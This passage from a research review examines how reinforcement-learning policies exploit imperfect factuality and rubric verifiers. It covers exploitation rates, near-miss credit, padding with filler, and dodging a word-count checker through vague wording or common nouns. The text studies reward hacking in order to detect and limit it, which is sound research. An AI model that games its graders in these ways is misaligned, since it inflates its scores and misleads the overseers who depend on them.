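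Because the false-refute rate is high, a change in style, like the one in the FactTune answers, could also raise the score without any new knowledge. The corrected figures imply that the search results support about 66% of all claims, while VeriScore's figure is 50%. If the corrected figures are right, a policy could gain up to 17 points just by wording its supported claims so that the verifier marks them as supported. The audit doesn't show whether this happened in any of the five models.

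### The same search results, then Wikipedia

The annotators could not use their own knowledge or run new searches, so the 3 to 5% figure measures how often VeriScore misreads its evidence. Like VeriScore's original validation, the audit misses false claims that misleading search results support. Training could make such claims more common without changing the audit's figures.

Amatya and colleagues also rechecked the biography claims with the same verifier, using passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. For the base model, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search had supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

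The order of the models changed as well. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the base model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. If FactGRPO had learned to exploit misleading search results, it should have done worse relative to the base model with Wikipedia. Its improvement is mild evidence against that kind of exploitation in this short run, although both tests used the same verifier.

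Most of the claims that lost support may still have been true. A short article about a little-known person leaves out many true details, and the verifier saw only 25-word passages from it. A wider collection of stored pages seems to reduce this problem. *VeriFact* (2025) compares stored web pages with live Google searches for more than 22,000 facts. The share of supported claims followed a similar pattern with both sources, but the stored pages left more claims undecided.

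The audit also covered the Wikipedia verdicts. People confirmed only 76% of the claims that the verifier accepted on that evidence, so 24% of accepted claims were false, eight times the figure for web search. Part of this increase comes from the verifier accepting far fewer claims with Wikipedia, about a fifth of the base model's. People confirmed 78% of its rejections, and the same conversion gives a false-support rate of roughly 7%. The false-support rate and the false share of accepted claims therefore changed by very different amounts.

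### Filler, repeats and song titles

Filler, meaning claims that were supported but irrelevant, was common in the trained models' answers, but it was also common before training. Every model that wrote at length included filler in about two-fifths of its answers. On biographies, the share ranged from 36% for FactGRPO to 46%.

| Supported claims marked irrelevant, per answer | Base model | FactGRPO |
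|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-Fact | 4.0 | 4.4 |

These counts are upper limits, because many of the claims counted as filler did belong in the answer. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

FactGRPO's reward still encouraged filler. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the version trained without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision part of its reward was 0.93. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it mostly described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. As in Meta's run, the 0.1 for relevance in the full reward is too small to offset scores like these.

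Such answers show that the reward can favour filler, but the comparison with the base model does not clearly show that 400 training steps made filler more frequent. Meta's longer run is better evidence of how this incentive affects a policy given enough training.

VeriScore also credited items that add little or no information. It extracted bare song titles, such as "Come to Jesus", from FactGRPO's biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. In FactAlign's biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it twice counted the statement that she was a community leader, because the second copy said "an community leader". Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 audited items were not claims. Because the sample was balanced, that 8% does not estimate how common such items are in the models' answers.

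Repeated claims can distort any score based on the share of supported claims. In an example from *Core* (2024), a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct. Song and colleagues had criticised SAFE for extracting overlapping claims, for example that Longwood House is a museum and that it is one of the best museums. The Beavers example shows that VeriScore has not fully solved this problem.

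Factuality training does not always increase repetition. In a separate experiment, Amatya and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with FactAlign's method for three rounds. The share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, and the average answer length fell from 705 words to 593. But claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones.

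## Rubric-based training: verifier errors tracked checkpoint by checkpoint

Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring when a verifier's errors begin to grow. They trained a policy against a verifier and had three stronger models recheck the verifier's verdicts every 25 steps. Amatya and colleagues audited finished models, so their labels cannot show when the growth begins.

Their verifier graded each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that prompt, and did not check whether claims were true. One medical criterion, for example, requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A rubric verifier checks whether a statement from the rubric appears in the answer, whereas a claim verifier checks whether the evidence supports a statement from the answer. Both have to judge whether a passage fully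 supports a given statement, so the mistakes made in one task may also appear in the other.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A rubric verifier needs no search, and an answer can meet every criterion while making false statements that no criterion mentions. The criteria for a prompt also stay the same throughout training, so the verdicts are easy to track across checkpoints, but the policy cannot choose safer claims, unlike in a factuality run.

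### Four runs and a panel of three models

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The reward was the share of rubric points that the verifier awarded. Language models also wrote the criteria in the rubrics, which came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *RubricHub* reports an average of more than 30 criteria per medical prompt.

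At each checkpoint, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same instructions as the verifier. When the verifier credited a criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues counted it as an error only if all three panel members rejected that criterion.

The graders were also tested against medical and science experts, on about 3,200 labels in each field. The measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common label doesn't dominate.

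| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Human experts do not agree with each other much more often. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 81.3 between two experts who graded the same answers in law and finance. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 67.2 for physicians on criteria from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians.

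The strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the two disagree, the panel may be wrong. Disagreement with the panel is stronger evidence of error for the weak verifier, which agreed with the experts less often. But the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on other prompts and rubrics, so nobody has measured the panel's accuracy on the trained policy's text.

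Mahmoud and colleagues describe their error figures as a conservative lower bound on what people would find, but the figures could be too high if the panel is consistently too strict. Requiring a unanimous panel removes doubtful cases. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three human experts on 4,052 judgments of financial reports, and the experts also disagreed among themselves on 60% of the items that split the models. However, unanimity does not remove mistakes that all three models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by one judge, and the median verdict of three language models matched the judge's wrong answer every time. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

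### What the exploitation rate counts

The main measure is the exploitation rate. Of the criteria that the verifier has newly credited since the previous checkpoint, it is the share that the whole panel rejects. This can be much higher than the false share of everything credited, as an invented example shows:

| | Checkpoint A | Newly credited | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited by the verifier | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
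| Of these, rejected by the panel | 200 | 65 | 265 |
| Share rejected | 20% | 65% | 24% |

An exploitation rate of 65% means that 65% of the new credit is undeserved, not that the verifier accepts 65% of unmet criteria. The false share of all credit rises by only four percentage points. If there are 3,000 criteria and the verifier accepts every one that the answer meets, the false-support rate, which is the share of unmet criteria it accepts, rises only from 9% (200 of 2,200) to 12% (265 of 2,165).

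The exploitation rate can also rise when the verifier's error rates stay the same. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so some wrong credits appear and others disappear by chance. Suppose 60 appear and 60 disappear in each interval, so the total stays constant. If the policy also meets 100 more criteria in an early interval, 60 of the 160 new credits are wrong, and the exploitation rate is 38%. If it later meets only 20 more criteria per interval, 60 of the 80 new credits are wrong, and the rate is 75%.

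### The weak verifier got worse and the strong one did not

Mahmoud and colleagues had chosen their verifiers by comparing them with the panel on answers from the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. In the remaining disagreements, it wrongly refused credit.

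These figures can be used to estimate how much of each verifier's credit was wrong before training. The panel gave the untrained model roughly 30% of the rubric points in both fields. If the model also met about 30% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini correctly credited about 23 out of every 100 medical criteria and wrongly credited about 10, so 31% of its credit was wrong. The last column of the table gives the exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

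| Run | Agreement with panel before training | Estimated false share of all credit before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 82.9% | 31% | 39% → 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | 44% | 63% → 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

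The credit that the strong verifier newly gave during training was only slightly less reliable than the credit it gave before training, while the weak verifier's new credit was less reliable from the first interval and its reliability fell further as training continued.

The scores are better evidence of drift than the exploitation rate. GPT-4o-mini's score as verifier was highest at the final checkpoint in both fields, while the panel's score peaked midway and then slipped. If a verifier does better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, the identity q = s + (1 − r − s)p implies that its score must fall when true performance falls. So if the panel's score is treated as true performance, GPT-4o-mini's error rates must have changed. A fall in wrong refusals could have contributed to the gap, but the panel rejected most new credit in the later medical intervals and throughout the science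 run, which points mainly to false support.

In the medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested each policy on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. All scores below are out of 100.

| Step | Weak verifier: panel score | Weak verifier: HealthBench | Strong verifier: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
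| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%. The loss is small either way, and most of the policy's improvement was real. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept almost all of its gain. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model reached 66.2 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, but 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter grader.

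Mahmoud and colleagues did each of the four runs only once, so chance could have affected the curves. They repeated the medical run under the weak verifier with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel scored the larger policies higher, but new credit became unreliable at about the same pace.

False support does not always grow during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which incomplete tests inflated the reward by letting some wrong programs pass, but the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps.

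A verifier's weakness can also go unexploited for hundreds of steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time in a rubric judge, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers. They also kept a score without the bias, to detect when the two diverged. In six of eight runs, the policy began exploiting the bias, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. The share of answers showing the rewarded habit then usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. An audit at step 200 would have missed several of these cases.

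The errors in the run by Mahmoud and colleagues built up more gradually. GPT-4o-mini made scattered mistakes on thousands of different criteria, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a fixed bonus for one recognisable feature.

### Three ways to get undeserved credit

To find out why the weak verifier gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each error in one sentence and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Most fell into three groups. The criterion about pregnancy can illustrate all three, with invented answers:

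| Type of error | What the answer says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." | That this dilutes the blood |
| Implied content taken as stated | "Haemoglobin often drops because the blood is more dilute." | The comparison of plasma with red cells, which the reader has to infer |
| Loose topical match | "Blood volume rises by almost half in pregnancy." | Both the comparison and the dilution |

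All three answers are true, so this kind of error is very different from a false claim. Claim verifiers can still make similar mistakes.

VeriScore requires the evidence to support every part of a claim, but this rule keeps partial matches from passing only if the judge follows it. An error like FactTune's about Greta Gerwig's Oscar nomination could still pass.

Judges also give definite verdicts that the evidence does not justify. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four models on fact-checking and let them answer that the evidence was mixed or insufficient. On 150 claims with mixed evidence, the models still answered "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time, and they did so about as often when the evidence was insufficient. These rates combine both verdicts, so they do not show how often the models wrongly supported a claim.

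Legal citations provide closer evidence on loose topical matches. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions, because they accepted pages on a related topic that did not support the point. Telling the models to check the cited page helped, but they then rejected more valid citations. A claim verifier that reads search snippets has the same difficulty telling related text from supporting text.

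Xu and Verma did not train a policy against their judges, so their results show that these weaknesses exist in evidence-based checking, but not that they grow under training.

In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the number of undeserved credits grew while the proportions of the three types stayed nearly constant. The policy seems to have produced more answers of the kinds that GPT-4o-mini already misjudged, as selection by reward would do, rather than finding one special trick. If the same holds for claim verifiers, an audit of the base model's text could identify the main kinds of verifier error, but not how common they will become. The constant proportions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because broad categories can hide changes within them and because GPT-5.4 was explaining cases in which it had itself overruled the verifier.

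### A stopping signal without a panel

Grading every checkpoint with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy itself. Their self-internalization gap measures how much the policy's output changes when it is given the criteria.

At each checkpoint, the policy answers a prompt with the criteria included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of that answer, once with the criteria in view (ℓ_cond) and once with only the prompt (ℓ_prompt). The gap is

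Δ = ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond.

If the averages are −0.9 without the criteria and −0.6 with them, the gap Δ is −0.3. Δ rises towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that meet the criteria without being shown them. When training stops teaching the policy to meet the criteria, Δ stops rising, even if the verifier's score continues to increase. Apart from the averaging over tokens, Δ estimates the negative of the KL divergence between the policy's outputs with and without the criteria.

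The signal works only if the answers written with the criteria in view are good and stay good. These answers were much better than any the policy wrote without seeing the criteria. In the medical run under the weak verifier, they earned 75% to 83% of the panel's points throughout, while the policy's ordinary answers never exceeded 38%.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score across checkpoints was between 0.91 and 0.97. For the 7-billion-parameter medical policy under the weak verifier, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250. For the 14-billion one, both peaked at step 200, and for the 32-billion one, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak.

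The exact matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the panel's score was nearly flat around its peak. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the published values at steps 250 and 350 differ by only 0.03 points out of 100. Two curves that both rise quickly and then level off also tend to correlate highly. The more useful result is that the gap stalled and reversed under the weak verifiers but kept closing under the strong ones. Longer answers do not explain this, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

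A factuality run could not use the gap in this form, because it usually has no list of what a good answer should contain. The gap also does not measure whether the policy's statements are true.

### More false statements under the strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare, without a rubric, answers from before and after training. The table gives the average ratings, on a 1-to-7 scale, for the medical policy trained with the strong verifier.

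| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. As with the filler in Meta's run, the reward itself was incomplete. About 90% of the rubric points went to things an answer should include, and only 3.6% to criteria that required the verifier to check whether the content was correct. Answers almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

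The overall rating still fell less with a better verifier. Under the weak verifier, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. In science, it fell by only 0.31 points under the strong verifier.

The judges rated factual correctness by the number of errors in an answer, giving a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. The drop of 0.85 points therefore corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer, and does not mean that a larger share of the policy's claims was false. The judges' ratings were also not corrected against human labels.

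Separate claim counts suggest that the extra errors came mostly from the extra length. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Answers that met more of the rubric tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more incorrect claims (0.18), but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.03). A reward based only on factual precision would not have penalised these longer answers either, if their true and false claims grew in proportion.

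## Verifiers trained on the base model's own text

GPT-4o-mini and VeriScore both rely on general language models prompted to act as judges. Developers can instead train a small verifier for a single run on labelled answers from the base model. Such a verifier is fast because it doesn't search for evidence, but its training examples all come from before the run. Unless developers refit it from time to time, the text it scores becomes less like those examples as the policy changes.

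### Probes on a frozen model

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues built a verifier from probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for each word it processes. They often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model would misjudge the claim if asked.

The base model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. It wrote about 77,000 long answers, from which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million claims and checked them by web search. Gemini marked 65% as supported and 23% as not supported, and left the rest undecided. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations. Two find claims in an answer and flag those that are probably false. The other two grade the policy's attempts to correct or retract a flagged claim,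 and only these supply the reward.

During training, the policy writes an answer and the first two probes flag doubtful claims. For each flagged claim, the policy decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short continuation. The matching probe scores the continuation, and Gemma is prompted to reject it if it is unreadable or unspecific. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with at least $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Having Gemma grade the continuations in words was cheaper, but when Prasad and colleagues trained an earlier policy on such grades, it hallucinated more.

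### Drift in representations and drift in text

Let g be a probe and h_θ(y) the activations that a model with weights θ produces for text y. If the probe used the policy's own activations, the reward would be g(h_θ(y)). Training changes θ, so the same sentence could get a different score. The policy might also learn to produce activations that score well without writing more accurately.

Prasad and colleagues prevent drift in the representations by passing the policy's text through a frozen copy of the base model. The reward is then g(h₀(y)), so the same text in the same context always gets the same score. The text itself can still drift. Suppose the base model's successful corrections usually give an exact date, while its failed ones are vague. The probe may learn to associate exact dates with success, and the policy could then raise its reward by giving exact dates that are wrong.

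### What the re-test covered

The probe that flags false claims had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out text from the base model. In 94% of random pairs of one false and one true claim, it gave the false claim the higher score.

The finished system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as counted by Gemini. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions as the policy wrote, which led it to write the rest of the answer more carefully. The remaining 13 came from correcting or retracting the flagged claims themselves. The untrained model also reduced hallucinations by about 31% when it used the same probes and inserted its own corrections.

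Prasad and colleagues re-tested the two flagging probes on the trained policy's text. In ordinary answers, without inserted corrections, 88% of the flags were right and the probes caught 61% of the false claims. The appendix gives counts from earlier checkpoints, from which we can calculate how the miss rate changed. The miss rate corresponds to a claim verifier's false-support rate. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

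| Training step | False claims per answer | Share the probes missed | True claims wrongly flagged per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 37.9% | 1.2 |
| 60 | 17.5 | 38.0% | 1.2 |
| 120 | 17.1 | 37.8% | 1.2 |
| 180 | 16.4 | 37.9% | 1.2 |
| 240 | 16.1 | 38.8% | 1.2 |
| 360 | 15.8 | 39.3% | 1.3 |

The miss rate rose by only 1.4 points. The probes used the policy's own activations in this test, so the rise includes any effect of changes in the policy's representations as well as its text. The result also fits the earlier example of plain and subtle errors. The probes caught 62% of false claims at the start, but the kinds of claims they caught account for about three-quarters of the drop in false claims.

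This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The policy received no reward for getting a false claim past the flagging probes, and its answers barely changed. They averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred them to the base model's answers 50.9% of the time. Gemini also labeled the claims for the table, using the same instructions as for the probes' training data, so the table would not show errors that Gemini overlooks. The researchers spot-checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report an agreement rate.

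When the policy inserted its corrections into the answer, the miss rate was 44%, compared with 38% for the untrained model in the same set-up. Some of this increase may not be due to drift, because the probes skip the inserted text and the trained policy inserts more of it, including failed corrections that contain new false claims.

### The probes that supplied the reward

The continuations changed much more than the answers did. Before training, the policy successfully corrected or retracted 17% of the false claims that the probes caught. After training, it did so for 52%, again as graded by Gemini. The reward probes were therefore exposed to both the larger change in text and direct pressure from training. Prasad and colleagues do not report the probes' accuracy on the trained policy's continuations.

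One test compared probe scores based on the base model's activations with scores based on the policy's own. The policy wrote 32 continuations per flagged claim, and the system took a majority vote on the action, then chose the continuation with the highest probe score. It succeeded on 55.5% of claims with the base model's activations and 55.3% with the policy's, so drift in the representations was negligible for this purpose. But both versions scored the same text, so the comparison does not measure drift in the text.

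The rise from 17% to 52% is good evidence that the reward probes remained useful. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the probes, Gemini's grades should have stalled. One ambiguous sign of weakening is that choosing among 32 continuations raised the success rate by 13.6 points before training but only 3.1 points after. The probes may have become worse at telling good continuations from bad ones, or the policy's 32 attempts may have become more alike. The majority vote also affects both figures.

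When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model kept the claim 29% to 43% of the time, depending on the seed, but the trained policy almost never did. This side effect came from the reward rules rather than from probe error, because maintaining a claim always earned zero, even if the claim was true.

### KLCF: a truthfulness model without evidence

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLCF, a method from Baidu that also searches for evidence before training rather than during it. For each question, the base model, a version of Qwen2.5, writes eight answers, and a larger Qwen model checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims together become training data for a truthfulness model.

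The reward has two main parts. A checklist verifier rewards the answer for including the facts on the checklist without contradicting them. The truthfulness model scores each claim in the answer from memory, and the reward includes the average. True but off-topic claims earn nothing from the checklist verifier, which should discourage the filler seen in Meta's run, but they can still raise the average truthfulness score.

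| Verifier | Trained on | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist verifier | Answers by DeepSeek-R1 | 90.1% of 81 English questions, 87.8% of 147 Chinese ones |
| Truthfulness model, 7B | Claims by the 7B base model | 81.9% of 3,000 claims |
| Truthfulness model, 14B | Claims by the 14B base model | 83.5% of 3,000 claims |
| Truthfulness model, 32B | Claims by the 32B base model | 83.3% of 3,000 claims |

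Only the truthfulness models learned from the base model's text. Li and colleagues at Baidu built their own test sets but do not say which model wrote the text. They report no test of either verifier on the trained policy's answers. They used the same small test sets to choose the best of three versions of the checklist verifier, which probably makes its reported accuracy slightly too high.

The truthfulness tests contained equal numbers of true and false claims, unlike the base model's answers. Of the 14B model's claims that Wikipedia could settle, it refuted fewer than 5%. If the truthfulness model misjudges 16.5% of claims of each kind, about four in five of the claims it rejects are true. Training on its score alone should therefore make a policy cautious, as these results for the 14B model suggest:

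| Reward | Precision, LongWiki | Recall, LongWiki | Win rate against base, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both, in the chosen mix | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

LongWiki and LongFact are sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. Precision and recall again come from a verifier with retrieved evidence.

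In the run with both rewards, the average truthfulness score on the training prompts rose from 0.85 to 0.95, which cut the gap to a perfect score by two-thirds. On the test prompts, the share of unsupported claims fell much less, from 56.5% to 44.8% on LongWiki and from 31.5% to 29.6% on LongFact. The policy may have learned to get claims past the truthfulness model faster than it learned to be accurate. But the training and test prompts differed, and the policy's outputs grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. Also, about 17% of the base model's claims could be neither confirmed nor refuted using Wikipedia. The truthfulness model never trained on such claims, but the test verifier counts them as unsupported.

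The Qwen model that labelled the truthfulness model's training data was also the test verifier, so its errors could go undetected in the results, as with Gemini and the probes.

### CorVer: counting instead of learning

*Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CorVer, which scores sentences without fitting a truth classifier to any model's text. A small frozen language model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, such as "Philadelphia Flyers" and "Stanley Cup". CorVer then counts how often the words of both occur near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points if the count is zero and gains 0.1 if it is 20 or more. The model being trained answers short questions, and most of its reward depends on whether its final answer matches a known one.

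The researchers labelled 700 sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check whether those with higher counts were more often correct. Just under a quarter of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. They applied the same thresholds to six models from three families but report no such check for the other five or for any trained policy. The count for a given pair of names cannot change, because the copy of Wikipedia is fixed, but the share of high-count sentences that are true can still change when the model's text does.

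Fan and colleagues acknowledge that CorVer does not account for how the subject and object are related. "The Buffalo Sabres won the Stanley Cup in 1975" would almost certainly earn the bonus, although the Sabres lost that year's final. A policy could therefore raise its reward by linking famous names that often appear together, whether or not the stated relationship is true.

A policy trained against CorVer could also make errors that the count misses, because CorVer checks only the first usable pair in a sentence. One trained policy wrote that the Flyers had beaten the Sabres in game 5 on May 19. The deciding game was game 6, on May 27, but the sentence received the full bonus because CorVer extracted "the team" as the subject, and "team" appears near "Buffalo Sabres" more than 16,000 times. Replacing a name with a common noun can therefore raise the count. Sentences with no usable pair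 score zero, so vague wording also avoids the penalty.

In an earlier version of the study, the policy appeared to game a different rule. When the researchers checked every pair in a sentence and used the lowest count, the policy's answers were almost three-quarters shorter than under the standard rule, and less accurate. They concluded that the policy was avoiding low counts by writing less.

Training under the standard rule showed no similar sign of trouble. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, FActScore's word-prediction method rated 85.0% of the facts in the trained policy's reasoning as supported, compared with 83.7% before training. The known answers probably helped, because a correct final answer earns at least 3 points more than a wrong one, while the average count reward can vary by only 0.3. Training for long factual answers usually has no known answers to check against, so the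 count would have to supply more of the reward, and the policy would gain more by exploiting it.

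## Which output changes lower verifier accuracy, and how quickly

Training changed the policy's text in all of these runs, but few researchers checked whether the verifier made more mistakes on the new text. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked most often in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though their verifier graded answers against rubrics without looking for evidence.

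| Case and verifier | What training rewarded | Change in the output | Who checked the verifier | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore validation | Nothing (no training) | Three different systems wrote the text | Trained fact-checkers | – |
| FactTune: FActScore | A higher supported share, through stored pairs | Plainer, more encyclopedic sentences | People, averages only | Before and after |
| Meta: VeriScore | Supported share, detail and relevance | More general claims, and true claims off topic | Nobody | – |
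| Binary RAR: contradiction check | No contradiction in the answer | Less than half as many claims in biographies | Nobody | – |
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*: VeriScore | Five different rewards | Little change under the VeriScore reward | Two of the researchers, one figure for all models | After |
| Mahmoud and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Share of rubric points | Much longer answers, more near misses | Three stronger models | Every 25 steps |
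| *Features as Rewards*: probes | Successful corrections and retractions | More corrections, ordinary answers almost the same | Gemini, flagging probes only | Six points over 360 steps |
| KLCF: truthfulness model | Checklist facts and average truthfulness | Longer answers | Nobody, on trained text | – |
| CorVer: word counts | Correct final answer and high counts | Little sign of change under the standard rule | The researchers, base model only | Before |

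Only the rubric runs and the probe study tracked verifier error during training, and both used labels from language models. The weak rubric verifier became steadily less reliable, while the probes' reliability barely changed. This is probably because only the rubric policy gained reward from the tracked errors.

### Style, claim type and topic

| Kind | Change | Does it raise false support? |
|---|---|---|
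| Style | Plain, encyclopedic sentences | Not shown; it may have reduced false refutes |
| Style | Wording that makes a judge more confident | Not measured |
| Claim type | Answers that almost meet a criterion | Yes, according to a panel of models |
| Claim type | True details combined wrongly | Suspected from single examples |
| Claim type | Truisms and repeated claims | No; the reward stops measuring useful content |
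| Topic | True claims that are off topic | No; the reward stops measuring whether the answer helps |
| Topic | Details that the stored evidence does not cover | Expected from the design, but nobody has observed it |

Near misses are the only change in the table with measured evidence of more false support. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits across their four runs. Of the three types described earlier, partly met compound criteria made up 36.0%, implied content 34.6% and loose matches 29.4%. The verifier made these errors even though its instructions were to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so VeriScore's similar rule for claims may not offer much protection.

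Changes in style could also lower the verifier's accuracy if it has a stylistic weakness. Wang and colleagues planted such weaknesses in a judge, and most of their policies learned to exploit them. Nobody has shown that a claim verifier has a comparable weakness.

The evidence may also overrepresent filler, because filler is easier to notice than false support. A researcher who reads a few answers will see a paragraph on immigration law instead of a biography, but has to look up each claim to find false support. In most of these studies, researchers reported what they saw in the answers and did not label claims, so the small number of documented cases of false support is weak evidence that it was rare.

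### Selection without any trick

Repeated rounds of selection can raise the false-support rate much further than the single step in the earlier example of plain and subtle errors, even if the verifier's acceptance rate for each type of claim stays the same. Suppose 90% of a policy's false claims are precise, such as a wrong date, and the verifier accepts 5% of them. The other 10% are compound, such as a real actor in a real film but in the wrong role, and the verifier accepts 40% of those. The overall false-support rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

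Suppose each round of training keeps false claims of each type in proportion to how often the verifier accepts that type, and the policy then writes new claims with the same mix of types as the ones kept.

| Rounds of training | Precise | Compound | False-support rate | False claims left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 52.9% | 47.1% | 21.5% | 85 |
| 2 | 12.3% | 87.7% | 35.7% | 18 |
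| 3 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 39.4% | 7 |

The verifier accepts compound claims eight times as often as precise ones, so each round multiplies the ratio of compound to precise claims by eight. The rate levels off at 40%.

The last column assumes that the policy never replaces a lost false claim with another false one. Under that assumption, the number of false claims the verifier accepts falls from 85 to about 3. If the policy instead kept writing 1,000 false claims in the new mix, the number accepted would rise to 394. The false-support rate is the same in both cases.

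The example leaves out several things that matter in a real run:

- **True claims.** A verifier that accepts 90% of true claims favours them 18 to 1 over precise errors, but only 2.25 to 1 over compound ones. Training should therefore replace both kinds of error with true claims, and compound errors more slowly.
- **The KL penalty.** Under a penalty, acceptance makes a claim more likely but does not decide whether it survives. If acceptance only doubled a claim's weight, the ratio of compound to precise claims would grow by a third per round, and the policy would need just over seven rounds to move as far as it does here in one.
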